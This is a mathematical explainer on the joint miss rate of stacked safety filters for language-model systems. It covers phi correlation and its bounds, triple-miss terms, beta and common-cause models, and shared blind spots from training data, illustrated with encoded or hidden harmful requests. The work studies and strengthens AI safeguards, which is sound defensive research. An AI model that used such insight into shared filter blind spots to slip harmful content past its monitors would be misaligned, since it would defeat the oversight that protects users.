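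The covariance form is the closest thing the OR-rule has to the bias–variance–covariance decomposition. For two filters with the same miss rate p, the mean squared error of the averaged verdicts is

p² + ½ × p(1 − p) + ½ × φp(1 − p)

This has the same form as Ueda and Nakano's formula for two members, with a squared average error, half a variance and half a covariance. As in the ten-input example, the variation here is across inputs, not training sets. Under the OR-rule, the joint miss rate is p² + φp(1 − p), which has no variance term and includes the full covariance. At φ = 0.3, the squared error of the average is 0.0685 and the joint miss rate is 0.037. The covariance term makes up a much larger share of the joint miss rate, so an error in estimating φ matters more for a stack than for an average.

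### Limits on the joint miss rate and on φ

Two filters cannot share more misses than the better one has, so the joint miss rate is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. It also has a lower limit. The share of inputs that at least one filter misses is p₁ + p₂ minus the joint miss rate, and this share cannot exceed 1. Together,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

*Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) calls these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds for probabilities. If each filter misses fewer than half of the harmful inputs, the lower bound is zero.

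The bounds also restrict φ. Suppose B is the better filter, so p₂ is smaller than p₁. The overlap is greatest when A misses everything that B misses, which makes the joint miss rate p₂. Putting p₂ into the covariance form and solving for φ gives

largest possible φ = √( p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂)) )

The correlation can equal 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, because the miss indicators a and b would have to match on every harmful input. If A misses 100 of 1,000 harmful inputs and B misses 50, then B catches at least 50 of the inputs that A misses, so the correlation must be below 1.

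The ceiling on φ is 0.69 for miss rates of 10% and 5%, and 0.30 for 10% and 1%. If A misses 10% and B misses 1%, a φ of 0.30 means that A catches nothing that B misses, so the joint miss rate is 1%, the same as for B alone. By contrast, when both filters miss 10%, each still catches 63% of the other's misses at the same φ. This is why Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing φ across pairs with different miss rates without first normalising it.

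φ also has a minimum. For two filters that each miss 10%, it is about −0.11, because at that value they already share no misses. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues show that ignoring these limits can produce an impossible probability. For events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, φ can only lie between about −0.33 and 0.76, and entering −1 into the formula gives a joint probability of −0.123. Anyone who varies φ in a risk calculation therefore has to work out the permitted range first.

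Pohle and colleagues conclude that φ measures how close two events are to being identical and is a poor measure of dependence. In one of their examples, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. The link between vaccination and survival looks strong, yet φ is only 0.23. They recommend measures such as Cole's coefficient, which divides a positive covariance by the largest covariance that the two rates allow, and which is 0.83 here. For two filters with equal miss rates and a positive φ, Cole's coefficient equals φ. For the filters that miss 10% and 1%, it would correctly be 1 at complete overlap, where A adds nothing to B. But φ can still be used to calculate the joint miss rate, together with the two miss rates it came from.

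### What the second filter adds

Adding filter B to filter A reduces the miss rate from p₁ to the joint miss rate. The reduction is the share of harmful inputs that A misses and B catches. For equal miss rates, it is

p − p² − φp(1 − p) = (1 − φ) × p(1 − p)

With φ = 0.3, the second filter therefore keeps 70% of the benefit it would have with independent misses. In the example with 1,000 inputs, B catches 63 of A's 100 misses instead of 90. The benefit disappears only if B misses everything that A misses, which requires φ = 1 when the miss rates are equal but not when they differ.

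With a 30% loss of benefit, the number of harmful inputs that get through both filters rises from 10 to 37. The ratio of the actual joint miss rate to the one predicted by multiplication grows as the filters improve. If each filter misses 1% and φ is still 0.3, multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 0.01%, while the actual rate is 0.307%, about 31 times higher. Dividing the joint miss rate by p gives the share of A's misses that B also misses, p + φ(1 − p), which is close to φ when p is very small. So with φ = 0.3, the second of two very good filters removes about 70% of the first filter's misses, however small p is. At a miss rate of 1%, adding the second filter reduces misses by a factor of about 3, while multiplication predicts a factor of 100. A φ of 0.3 is not a pessimistic assumption, since Yang cites an earlier study that found values from 0.30 to 0.75 in all fifteen pairs it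 could measure.

Improving one filter can make the pair worse. If p₁ stays the same, the joint miss rate changes by p₁ times the change in p₂, plus the change in the covariance. Improving B lowers the first term, but the covariance can rise by more than that term falls. *SpecLook* (2026) measured this effect in two models that answered 6,294 questions about images. A perfect selector picks a right answer whenever either model has one. Like the OR-rule, it fails only when both models are wrong. When the second model received a view shared with the first, its error rate fell from 18.7% to 15.5%, but the correlation between the two models' errors rose from 0.43 to 0.54, and the joint error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points.

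The disagreement form explains how this is possible. The average error rate fell by 1.6 points, since only one of the two models improved. Joint errors still rose by 0.41 points, so the disagreement rate must have fallen by about 4 points. The models were question answerers, not safety filters, but the arithmetic is the same. A developer who retrains one filter and sees its miss rate fall should test the pair again before concluding that the stack has improved.

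### Equal disagreement, unequal safety

Disagreement alone is a poor guide to choosing a pair of filters. Suppose two filters each miss 6% of harmful inputs and disagree on 10%, meaning that exactly one of them misses those inputs. Their joint miss rate is 6% − 5% = 1%. If two other filters also disagree on 10% but each miss 20%, their joint miss rate is 20% − 5% = 15%.

Kuncheva and Whitaker describe disagreement as symmetric, meaning that it stays the same if every right answer becomes wrong and every wrong answer becomes right. The correlation φ is also symmetric. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of harmful inputs disagree on 18% of them, and so do two independent filters that each miss 90%. In both cases φ is zero, but the joint miss rate is 1% for the first pair and 81% for the second. Kuncheva and Whitaker's double-fault measure, the share of inputs on which both classifiers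 are wrong, is not symmetric. Measured on harmful inputs, it is the joint miss rate.

Searching for the filter that disagrees most with an existing one can lead to a useless choice. The identity can be rearranged as average miss rate = joint miss rate + ½ × disagreement rate. More disagreement therefore means a higher average miss rate unless joint misses fall, a trade-off that *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) also describes for voting classifiers. The extreme case is a filter that never flags anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter meant to detect unusual tokens, and at the threshold they set, it blocked none of 100 unmodified harmful prompts. Their guard model blocked 98 of the same prompts. The two disagreed on 98% of the prompts, and their average miss rate was 51%. The joint miss rate was 51% − 49% = 2%, the same as the guard model's alone. The correlation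 is undefined for this pair because the unusual-token filter's miss indicator is always 1 and so has no variance.

### Why unlabelled traffic is no longer enough

Disagreement between two classifiers, like Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity, doesn't depend on the right answer. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) uses this to estimate disagreement without labels. Masegosa and colleagues do the same, but add that it helps only if there is far more unlabelled than labelled data.

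Both works average over all inputs, so the identity gives the share of all inputs on which both classifiers are wrong. For safety filters, that share includes both harmful inputs that both filters pass and harmless inputs that both flag. Calculating the joint miss rate requires the disagreement rate on harmful inputs alone, which an operator cannot measure without labels.

The total number of disagreements can leave the joint miss rate uncertain, as an invented example shows. A system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and each of its two filters misses 10% of the harmful ones. The operator logs 1,116 disagreements. If 126 of them were on harmful inputs and 990 on harmless ones, the disagreement rate on harmful inputs is 12.6% and the joint miss rate is 3.7%. If all 1,116 were on harmless inputs, both filters missed the same harmful inputs, so the joint miss rate is 10%.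 The disagreement rate on harmless inputs is 1.0% in the first case and 1.1% in the second, so even a good estimate of that rate from earlier traffic might not distinguish the two cases.

Reviewers could label just the 1,116 disagreements, which is much less work than labelling all the traffic. This would show how many of them were on harmful inputs, but the identity also requires the average miss rate. To calculate that rate, reviewers would also need to find the harmful inputs that both filters missed, which are mixed in with many thousands of harmless inputs that both correctly passed. A test set made up entirely of known harmful inputs avoids this problem, but the operator can then run both filters on it and count the joint misses directly. The identity can explain that count, but it saves no labels.

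## Three or more filters: why pairwise covariance is not enough

The miss rates and φ determine the joint miss rate exactly for two filters, but with three or more, testing every pair is not enough to calculate how often all the filters miss the same input. Pairwise results are enough to calculate the squared error of an average.

### Squares and products

Suppose n filters have the miss indicators a₁ to aₙ. On a harmful input, the squared error of their averaged verdict is the square of their average miss indicator. Because aᵢ² = aᵢ, this is

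((a₁ + … + aₙ)/n)² = (1/n²) × (the sum of all aᵢ + the sum of all products aᵢaⱼ with i ≠ j)

Averaging over inputs turns each aᵢ into a miss rate and each aᵢaⱼ into the joint miss rate of a pair. Squaring multiplies at most two indicators together, however many filters there are, so both classical decompositions stop at pairs. *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling* (Buschjäger et al., 2020) explains this with derivatives. The third derivative of squared error is zero, so a second-order expansion is exact and reproduces the bias–variance–covariance decomposition. The logarithmic loss has a nonzero third derivative, and the error from stopping at second order can be arbitrarily large.

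Under the OR-rule, a stack fails when the product a₁a₂…aₙ equals 1. With two filters, this product is a pairwise term, so the identities for two filters are exact. With three, it is a product of three indicators, and no pairwise test measures its average.

### Three filters that look independent in pairs

If three filters each miss 10% of harmful inputs and each pair jointly misses 1%, every pairwise covariance is 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0, so each pair passes a test for independence. The table shows three such stacks, with invented counts for 1,000 harmful inputs.

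| Filters that miss the input | Stack 1 | Stack 2 (independent) | Stack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 730 | 729 | 720 |
| only A | 80 | 81 | 90 |
| only B | 80 | 81 | 90 |
| only C | 80 | 81 | 90 |
| A and B, not C | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| A and C, not B | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B and C, not A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1 | 10 |

In every stack, each filter misses 100 inputs and each pair shares 10 misses, but the triple miss rate is 0 in stack 1, 0.1% in stack 2 and 1% in stack 3. Any value in between is also possible. Keeping these counts fixed, each input added to the bottom row removes one from the top row and one from each row with exactly two misses, and adds one to each row with a single miss. The triple miss rate can't exceed 1%, because the rows with exactly two misses would then have negative counts.

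The averaged ensemble has the same squared error in all three stacks. An input that one filter misses contributes 1/9, an input that two miss contributes 4/9 and an input that all three miss contributes 1:

- Stack 1: (240 × 1/9 + 30 × 4/9 + 0) / 1,000 = 0.04
- Stack 2: (243 × 1/9 + 27 × 4/9 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.04
- Stack 3: (270 × 1/9 + 0 + 10) / 1,000 = 0.04

The filters' average error is 0.10 in each stack, so the mean ambiguity is always 0.06. A majority vote would reverse the OR-rule's ranking, in which stack 3 is the worst. The number of inputs that at least two filters miss is 30 in stack 1, 28 in stack 2 and 10 in stack 3.

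Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise error rates cannot determine how often three or more models are all wrong, and notes that the underlying mathematics is classical. Three filters have eight possible patterns of flags and passes, each with an unknown probability. These probabilities must sum to one, and the three miss rates and three pairwise miss rates give six more equations, which leaves one unknown undetermined. With ten filters, there are 1,024 patterns and only 56 equations.

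Even a positive correlation in every pair does not determine the triple miss rate. If φ = 0.3 for each pair in the example, each pair jointly misses 3.7%, and the triple miss rate can be anything from 0 to 3.7%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) shows a related problem in AI agents that work in several steps, where positive correlations between step failures do not guarantee that the failures cluster in a few runs. In the paper's counterexample, every pair of step failures is positively correlated, but the chance that a run contains at least one failure is 0.96, compared with 0.875 under independence.

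Pairwise joint miss rates do limit the triple miss rate. It cannot exceed the lowest joint miss rate of any pair, so a low rate for one pair guarantees a rate at least as low for the whole stack on the same inputs. Large overlaps also set a lower limit. If filters A, B and C each miss 100 of 1,000 inputs and each pair shares 64 misses (φ = 0.6), then B and C each miss 64 of the 100 inputs that A misses, so at least 28 of those inputs escape all three.

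### The third-order term

The covariance form for two filters extends to three if we add one more term. Write each miss indicator as its miss rate plus a deviation, for example a = p₁ + (a − p₁), multiply the three expressions and average. Every term with a single deviation averages zero, which leaves

triple miss rate = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁cov(b,c) + p₂cov(a,c) + p₃cov(a,b) + T

where T = E[(a − p₁)(b − p₂)(c − p₃)]. In the table, the covariances are zero and the product is 0.001, so T is −0.001 in stack 1, 0 in stack 2 and 0.009 in stack 3. With φ = 0.3 for every pair, the covariances are 0.027 and the triple miss rate is 0.0091 + T. Someone who leaves out T gets 0.91%, when the true rate may be four times as high or zero.

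A fourth filter adds three more terms like T, each involving the deviations of three filters, and one term involving the deviations of all four. Estimating T requires the verdicts of all three filters on the same inputs, and anyone who has those verdicts can directly count the inputs that all three miss.

How much this matters depends on the combination rule. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses invented figures for a care robot that is safe only if three layers all work. Its probability of being safe is 83.0% when calculated from the layers' separate and pairwise failure rates, and 82.6% when the triple failure rate of 0.4% is included. The triple failures are a small correction here because one failed layer is enough to make the robot unsafe, whereas under the OR-rule they are the entire failure rate.

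### A model in which some inputs are harder than others

Predicting the joint miss rate of a larger stack from pairwise results requires an assumption about the higher-order terms. A natural assumption is that some harmful inputs are harder to catch than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a filter built by a given process misses input x, and suppose that filters built by that process miss any given input independently. The chance that n filters all miss x is then θ(x)ⁿ, and the joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)ⁿ over harmful inputs.

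*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) develops this model for systems that return an AI's answer only if several verifiers all accept it. A wrong answer gets through only when every verifier misses the error, so the mathematics is the same as for filters under the OR-rule.

The model also needs a distribution for θ. Han's main choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same model for majority votes, gives the conversion from the average miss rate p and the correlation φ:

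α = p(1 − φ)/φ and β = (1 − p)(1 − φ)/φ

For p = 0.10 and φ = 0.3, α is 0.233 and β is 2.1. Most inputs are then easy to catch, and about 43% have a θ below 0.01. About 4.5% have a θ above 0.5, so most filters of this kind would miss them.

If k filters have already missed an input, the beta distribution gives the next one a probability of (α + k)/(α + β + k) of missing it too. For the second filter this is 1.233/3.333 = 37%, and the joint miss rate is 10% × 37% = 3.7%, in agreement with the exact formula for pairs. Continuing in the same way gives:

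| Filters in the stack | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate in the beta model | Last filter's miss rate on inputs that all the others missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 2 | 1% | 3.7% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.2% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.8% | 67% |

All five filters are equally good on the full set of harmful inputs. The later ones do worse because the earlier filters have already caught the easy inputs. Han calls this a survivorship effect. Three independent filters would have a joint miss rate of 0.1%, but in the beta model it takes fifteen filters to reach that level. The joint miss rate still approaches zero, roughly in proportion to n^−β for large n, so doubling an already large stack divides it by about 4.3.

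In Han's own example, each verifier misses 30% of wrong answers, also with a correlation of 0.3. If half of all candidate answers are correct and the verifiers never reject a correct one, 0.24% of the answers returned by five independent verifiers would be wrong. The beta model gives 4.7%, about twenty times as many. Han tested the estimation methods only on simulated data.

### How well the beta model fits real filters

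Yang's measurements allow a small test of the beta model, because four language models judged the same 560 harmful actions. This time, a referral to a human reviewer counts as a miss. On average, a model misses 13.3% of the actions and a pair jointly misses 38.3 of the 560, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.44. From these two averages alone, the beta model predicts 25 joint misses for three language models and 19 for four. Yang observed an average of 24.5 across the four possible groups of three and 19 for all four. Multiplying the four miss rates, which assumes that the models miss independently, predicts 0.16 joint misses for all four.

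The fit is much worse if referrals count as catches. The beta model then predicts 13 joint misses for three language models and 8.6 for four, while the observed numbers are 10.25 and 5. One language model refers many actions to a human, and under this definition it misses only 8 of the 560. Four filters can't jointly miss more than the best one misses alone, so the prediction of 8.6 is impossible. The beta model assumes that all the filters have the same probability of missing a given input, which is clearly wrong here.

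The beta model also assumes that the same inputs are hard for any new filter. With referrals counted as misses again, a fifth filter like the four language models should miss about 79%, or 15, of the 19 actions that got past them. Yang's set of fixed text patterns missed 2. The patterns miss 13.9% on the full test set, about the same as a typical language model, so they helped because different actions were hard for them. Two misses are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference from 15 is large. The beta model is therefore reasonable for predicting what more filters of the same kind would add, but poor for a filter that works differently.

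### The common-cause bound

In the beta model, no input is certain to escape every filter, so the joint miss rate can be made arbitrarily low by adding filters. This is no longer true if the filters share a failure. For example, if they all depend on the same software to decode text, an encoding the software cannot read may get past every one of them.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, derives a bound for this case. Let B be a shared failure event with probability g, where g is at most γ. When B does not occur, the filters miss independently, and filter j has a miss rate of at most εⱼ. Splitting the joint miss rate according to whether B occurs gives

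joint miss rate = g × P(all miss, given B) + (1 − g) × P(all miss, given no B)

We don't know how the filters behave during B, so we have to allow for the worst case, in which they all miss. Independence limits the other probability to the product of the εⱼ. The joint miss rate is therefore at most g + (1 − g) × ε₁ε₂…εₙ. This expression increases with g, so replacing g with its upper limit gives

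joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ε₂…εₙ

Adding filters shrinks the product towards zero, but the bound never falls below γ. Under these assumptions, an operator who wants to certify a joint miss rate of 0.1% has to show that γ is at most 0.1%. If γ is higher, the operator has to make the shared failure rarer, because better filters do not help. The actual joint miss rate may still be lower than γ, since some filters may work during B. It is guaranteed to be at least γ only if B makes every filter miss.

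If we assume that B makes every filter miss, we can compare this model with the beta model. A shared failure on 3.2% of harmful inputs and independent misses on 7% of the rest again give each filter a miss rate of 10% and each pair a φ of 0.3. Two filters jointly miss 3.7%, as before. Three jointly miss 3.3%, and five jointly miss 3.2%, which is four times the 0.8% for five filters in the beta model. Both models fit every pairwise test perfectly, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the third, fourth and fifth filters are worth adding.

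Testing a few more filters may not settle which model is right. Han simulated two sets of wrong answers. In one, every verifier was certain to miss 10% of the answers, and in the other, each verifier had a 97% chance of missing each of those same answers. The results were nearly indistinguishable with five verdicts per answer but clearly different with fifty. A stack of five filters could therefore have a minimum miss rate that adding filters cannot lower and that its own test results do not reveal.

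### Evidence from a large pool of models

Chen measured how much pairwise correlations leave out, using 67 language models' answers to the same 330 mathematics questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2%. Chen compared this rate with the prediction of a Gaussian copula, which gives each language model a normally distributed score on every question and counts an answer as wrong if the score is below a threshold. With the correlations between scores fitted to the error rates of every pair, the copula predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.3% of the questions, less than half the observed rate.

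A simpler version with one common correlation was accurate for pairs but increasingly wrong for larger groups. For the full pool, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction. Chen attributes the gap to a common failure component, meaning questions that all the models get wrong. That is plausible, but 17 questions are not many, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A question with a wrong answer key would also look like a common failure. The same can happen in a test of filters if someone mislabels a harmless input as harmful and every filter correctly passes it.

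Chen also found that the gap is easy to exaggerate by using the wrong correlation. The average correlation between the models' 0/1 errors (φ) was 0.53, but the matching correlation between the underlying scores was 0.78. Entering 0.53 as the correlation between scores lowers the prediction to 0.16%, which makes the observed rate 32 times the predicted one. An operator who has measured φ therefore needs to convert it to a correlation between scores before using it in a Gaussian model.

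### CivicShield's interpolation formula

Some designers use a shortcut between independence and complete dependence. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, a proposed seven-layer defence for government chatbots, offers the formula

joint miss rate = (product of the miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ

where ρ is a "correlation factor" between 0 and 1. If we read ρ as φ, we can check the formula against the exact result for two filters. With p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.3, it gives 0.01^0.7 × 0.1^0.3 = 0.020, or 2.0%. The exact joint miss rate is 3.7%.

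The error has a simple explanation. For two filters with equal miss rates, the exact formula can be rearranged as

joint miss rate = (1 − φ) × p² + φ × p

This is a weighted arithmetic mean of p² and p, while Patil's formula is a weighted geometric mean of the same two numbers. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so the formula is too low whenever φ is between 0 and 1. The relative error grows as filters improve. At p = 0.01 and φ = 0.3, the formula gives 0.04%, and the exact rate is 0.31%.

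Patil's ρ may not be φ. The paper introduces the formula as a heuristic and does not define how to measure ρ, although it later proposes measuring the "correlation coefficient between layer failure events". An operator who has measured φ = 0.3 would have to enter ρ = 0.57 to get the correct 3.7% from the formula.

With unequal miss rates, the formula can also overestimate the joint miss rate, however ρ is interpreted. Patil considers four layers with estimated miss rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%. Their joint miss rate cannot exceed 5%, the lowest of their individual rates, but the formula gives 30% at ρ = 1. For ρ = 0.7, Patil's results table lists 8.2%, which is also above the 5% limit, although the formula gives 4.3%.

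Patil also states an upper bound on the joint miss rate, based on how much information the layers' features share. For two filters, the bound is p₁p₂e^(ωh), where ω is the feature overlap, between 0 and 1, and h is the product of the two standard deviations. Two identical copies of a filter with a 10% miss rate have ω = 1 and h = 0.09, so the bound is 0.01 × e^0.09, or 1.1%. But identical filters miss the same inputs, so their joint miss rate is 10%, which exceeds the bound.

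## Two sources of shared misses: training data and difficult inputs

The beta model assumes that filters built by the same process miss any given input independently. This may be false if they learn from the same data, because one flaw in the data can cause the same mistake in several of them. When two filters miss the same inputs in a test, the cause may be such a flaw, or the inputs may be hard for any filter of that kind. Developers need to know which, because training filters on separate data can prevent only the shared misses caused by flaws in the data.

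### Two covariances

Ueda and Nakano's formula and the formula for the joint miss rate both contain a covariance. In Ueda and Nakano's formula, the covariance is over repeated training runs at one fixed input, while in the joint miss rate it is over harmful inputs for two filters that are already trained.

Either covariance can be zero when the other is large. Suppose that, whatever data they train on, two filters miss every harmful request written in Base64, a common way of encoding text, and catch all the others. Retraining never changes a verdict, so the training covariance is zero at every input. Yet the filters miss the same inputs, so φ = 1. Now suppose instead that a shared training sample is sometimes so badly labelled that both filters miss every harmful request, and that otherwise both catch every one. The filters then miss each input in the same rounds, so the training covariance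 is large. But within any one round the verdicts are the same for every input, so the covariance across inputs is zero.

### The three-term formula

One formula can hold both sources of shared misses. Let a and b be the miss indicators of filters A and B, which now depend on the round of training as well as on the input. Over many rounds, A misses the harmful input x with probability θ₁(x) and B misses it with probability θ₂(x). Write k(x) for their training covariance on x. By the definition of covariance,

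P(both miss x) = θ₁(x)θ₂(x) + k(x)

Averaging over harmful inputs gives

expected joint miss rate = E[θ₁θ₂] + E[k]

The filters' expected miss rates are p₁ = E[θ₁] and p₂ = E[θ₂]. Applying the definition of covariance again, this time to the two difficulty functions across inputs, gives E[θ₁θ₂] = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂). Therefore

expected joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂) + E[k]

The three terms are the difficulty covariance, the average training covariance and the product of the miss rates. The decomposition follows from the law of total covariance. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, derive the same formula for two programs written for the same task. Their counterpart to shared training data is "common influences", meaning anything uncertain that affects both development teams, such as a correction to the specification.

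Different mistakes contribute to each term:

- **Product of the miss rates.** Filter A misses a request because of a misspelt chemical name, and filter B happens to miss the same request because of its odd punctuation. Some coincidences of this kind occur even if all inputs are equally hard and the filters share nothing.
- **Difficulty covariance.** Someone hides a harmful request in the middle of a long, harmless document. Most filters built in the usual way miss it, even if each has its own training data.
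- **Training covariance.** Annotators wrongly labelled several requests about a certain pesticide as harmless, and both filters trained on those labels. With another sample, both would probably have caught such requests.

### An example with encoded requests

Suppose that 10% of harmful inputs are encoded. A filter catches all of these if its training data include encoded examples, and none otherwise. It always catches the other 90%. The table compares four ways of supplying the training data.

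| Encoded examples in the training data | Miss rate of each filter | Product of miss rates | Difficulty covariance | Average training covariance | Expected joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared sample, which includes them in half of all rounds | 5% | 0.25% | 2.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Two separate samples, each of which includes them in half of all rounds | 5% | 0.25% | 2.25% | 0 | 2.5% |
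| Two samples, of which exactly one includes them, chosen at random | 5% | 0.25% | 2.25% | −2.5% | 0 |
| No sample ever includes them | 10% | 1% | 9% | 0 | 10% |

In the top row, each filter has a θ of 0.5 on encoded inputs and 0 on the rest. The average of θ² is 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%, and subtracting the product of the miss rates leaves a difficulty covariance of 2.25%. Both filters miss an encoded input in half of all rounds, whereas independent misses would coincide in a quarter. The training covariance is therefore 0.25 on encoded inputs and 2.5% averaged over all inputs.

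Training the filters on separate samples halves their expected joint miss rate. The rate is still ten times the product of their individual miss rates, because encoded inputs remain harder than others for both filters. If exactly one filter is trained on encoded examples, the two never miss the same input, so their joint miss rate is lower than it would be if their misses were independent. If neither sample includes encoded examples, separating the data doesn't reduce the joint miss rate.

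These figures are averages over many rounds of training, and a test of one finished pair can give a very different result. With the shared sample, the test gives a joint miss rate of either 0 or 10%, never the 5% average. The covariance across inputs is 0 in the good rounds and 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09, or 9%, in the bad ones, so it averages 4.5%. The difficulty and training covariances add up to 4.75%. The remaining 0.25% is the covariance between the two filters' overall miss rates, which are both 0 in some rounds and both 10% in others. A test of one pair covers a single round, so its covariance leaves this part out.

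The split between the two sources also depends on what we imagine redrawing. If the developer has already drawn a shared sample that contains no encoded examples, every filter trained on it will miss encoded inputs. With that sample held fixed, θ is 1 on those inputs and the shared misses belong to the difficulty covariance. Salako and Strigini make the corresponding point about software, that two programs fail independently on any given input once every uncertain factor affecting both is fixed. Anyone who reports a training covariance should therefore list what varied between rounds, which might be only the sample, or also the labelling instructions and the pretrained language model from which both filters start.

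### Independent builds can still fail together

Software engineers worked on this problem long before language models had filters. For a safety system such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, two teams may write separate programs, either of which can trigger a shutdown. As under the OR-rule, the system fails only if both programs fail on the same input. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the theory of such systems.

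Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked whether programs fail independently if their developers work independently. They treat a finished program as a random draw from all the programs that developers might write for the task, and θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on input x. Independent draws make the training covariance zero. Since both programs come from the same population, they also have the same difficulty function, and the three-term formula becomes

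expected joint miss rate = p² + Var(θ)

Because a variance is never negative, independently written programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest, unless θ is the same for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is picked at random and both coins are tossed, each lands tails half the time. The probability that both do is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

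For two filters, this means that B's miss rate on the inputs that A misses is p + Var(θ)/p instead of p.

This dependence can arise even when no input is very difficult. In their calculations for majority voting, Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution in which almost 99% of inputs have a θ of zero and none has a θ above 0.10, so the average failure rate is about 0.02%. For two programs under the OR-rule, the expected joint failure rate is then 0.0006%, about 145 times the product of their individual rates. The second program would still catch 97% of the first one's failures.

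An example by Littlewood and colleagues has a similar gap between the actual joint failure rate and the product of the individual rates, but a much worse outcome. It has four possible programs and five possible inputs, with θ values of 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. The easiest input occurs 99% of the time. A single program fails 0.58% of the time, and two independently written programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the product of 0.0034%. The second program therefore catches only 36% of the first one's failures. An operator cannot judge from a large ratio between the actual rate and the product whether a second filter is worth having, because that depends on how hard the inputs missed by the first filter are.

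The best-known test of independence is an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. Littlewood and colleagues report that a million test cases provided overwhelming evidence that the versions did not fail independently. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote still failed about a tenth as often, on average, as single versions, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. The theory likewise predicts only the average over everything a process might produce, so it cannot replace a test of the pair that someone has actually built.

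### Different processes and opposite weaknesses

Filters need not come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so for independent builds

expected joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then has fewer shared misses than it would if the misses were independent.

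Suppose that half of harmful inputs are in English and half are in Chinese. Process A produces filters that miss 2% of the English inputs and 18% of the Chinese ones. Process B produces filters with these rates reversed. Process C produces filters that miss 40% of the English inputs and 20% of the Chinese ones.

| Pair, built independently | Product of miss rates | Difficulty covariance | Expected joint miss rate |
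|---|---|---|---|
| A and another A | 1% | 0.64% | 1.64% |
| A and B | 1% | −0.64% | 0.36% |
| A and C | 3% | −0.80% | 2.20% |

Filters from A and B complement each other. C's difficulty covariance with A is even more negative than B's, but C is so much weaker that a second filter from A would be better. Littlewood and colleagues warn about this case. A developer who looks only for a process with different weaknesses may choose one whose filters miss too much.

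A comparison with pairs from a single process shows when mixing is safe. Expanding (θ₁ − θ₂)², averaging over inputs and rearranging gives

E[θ₁θ₂] = ½(E[θ₁²] + E[θ₂²]) − ½E[(θ₁ − θ₂)²]

The left side is the expected joint miss rate of a mixed pair. E[θ₁²] is the rate for two filters from the first process, and E[θ₂²] is the rate for two from the second. The mixed pair's expected joint miss rate is therefore no higher than the average of the rates for the two unmixed pairs. The equation has the same form as the disagreement identity for two finished filters, with the difference between difficulty functions in place of disagreement between verdicts.

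If the two unmixed pairs are equally good, as with A and B, a mixed pair can't be worse than either. Littlewood and Miller proved this for independent builds, and Salako and Strigini proved it for builds affected by the same common influences. So a developer who has no reason to prefer two filters from A over two from B should build one of each. The advice also extends to larger stacks under the OR-rule. According to Littlewood and colleagues, if five programs are built with three methods that are equal in the relevant respects, using the methods two, two and one times is better than using them three, one and one times.

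There is little evidence for negative difficulty covariance. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Yang's language model and text patterns missed about as many actions in common as multiplying their miss rates predicts, which suggests that very different filters can at least have a difficulty covariance near zero.

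Two filters can miss the same attacks even if they read different material. Reactor designers sometimes use two programs, one that decides from temperature and one that decides from pressure. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) argues that the failures of such programs are still likely to be positively correlated, because the same situations may be hard for both. An input classifier and an output classifier have a similar problem. If a user asks for instructions in code words and the chatbot answers in the same code words, both the prompt and the answer are hard to recognise as harmful.

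### Why shared blind spots belong to the bias

Ueda and Nakano's formula places blind spots in a term where someone looking for shared mistakes may not expect them. Take a filter's miss indicator as its output, so that the right answer on every harmful input is 0. The expected output on input x is θ(x), so

bias at x = θ(x) − 0 = θ(x)

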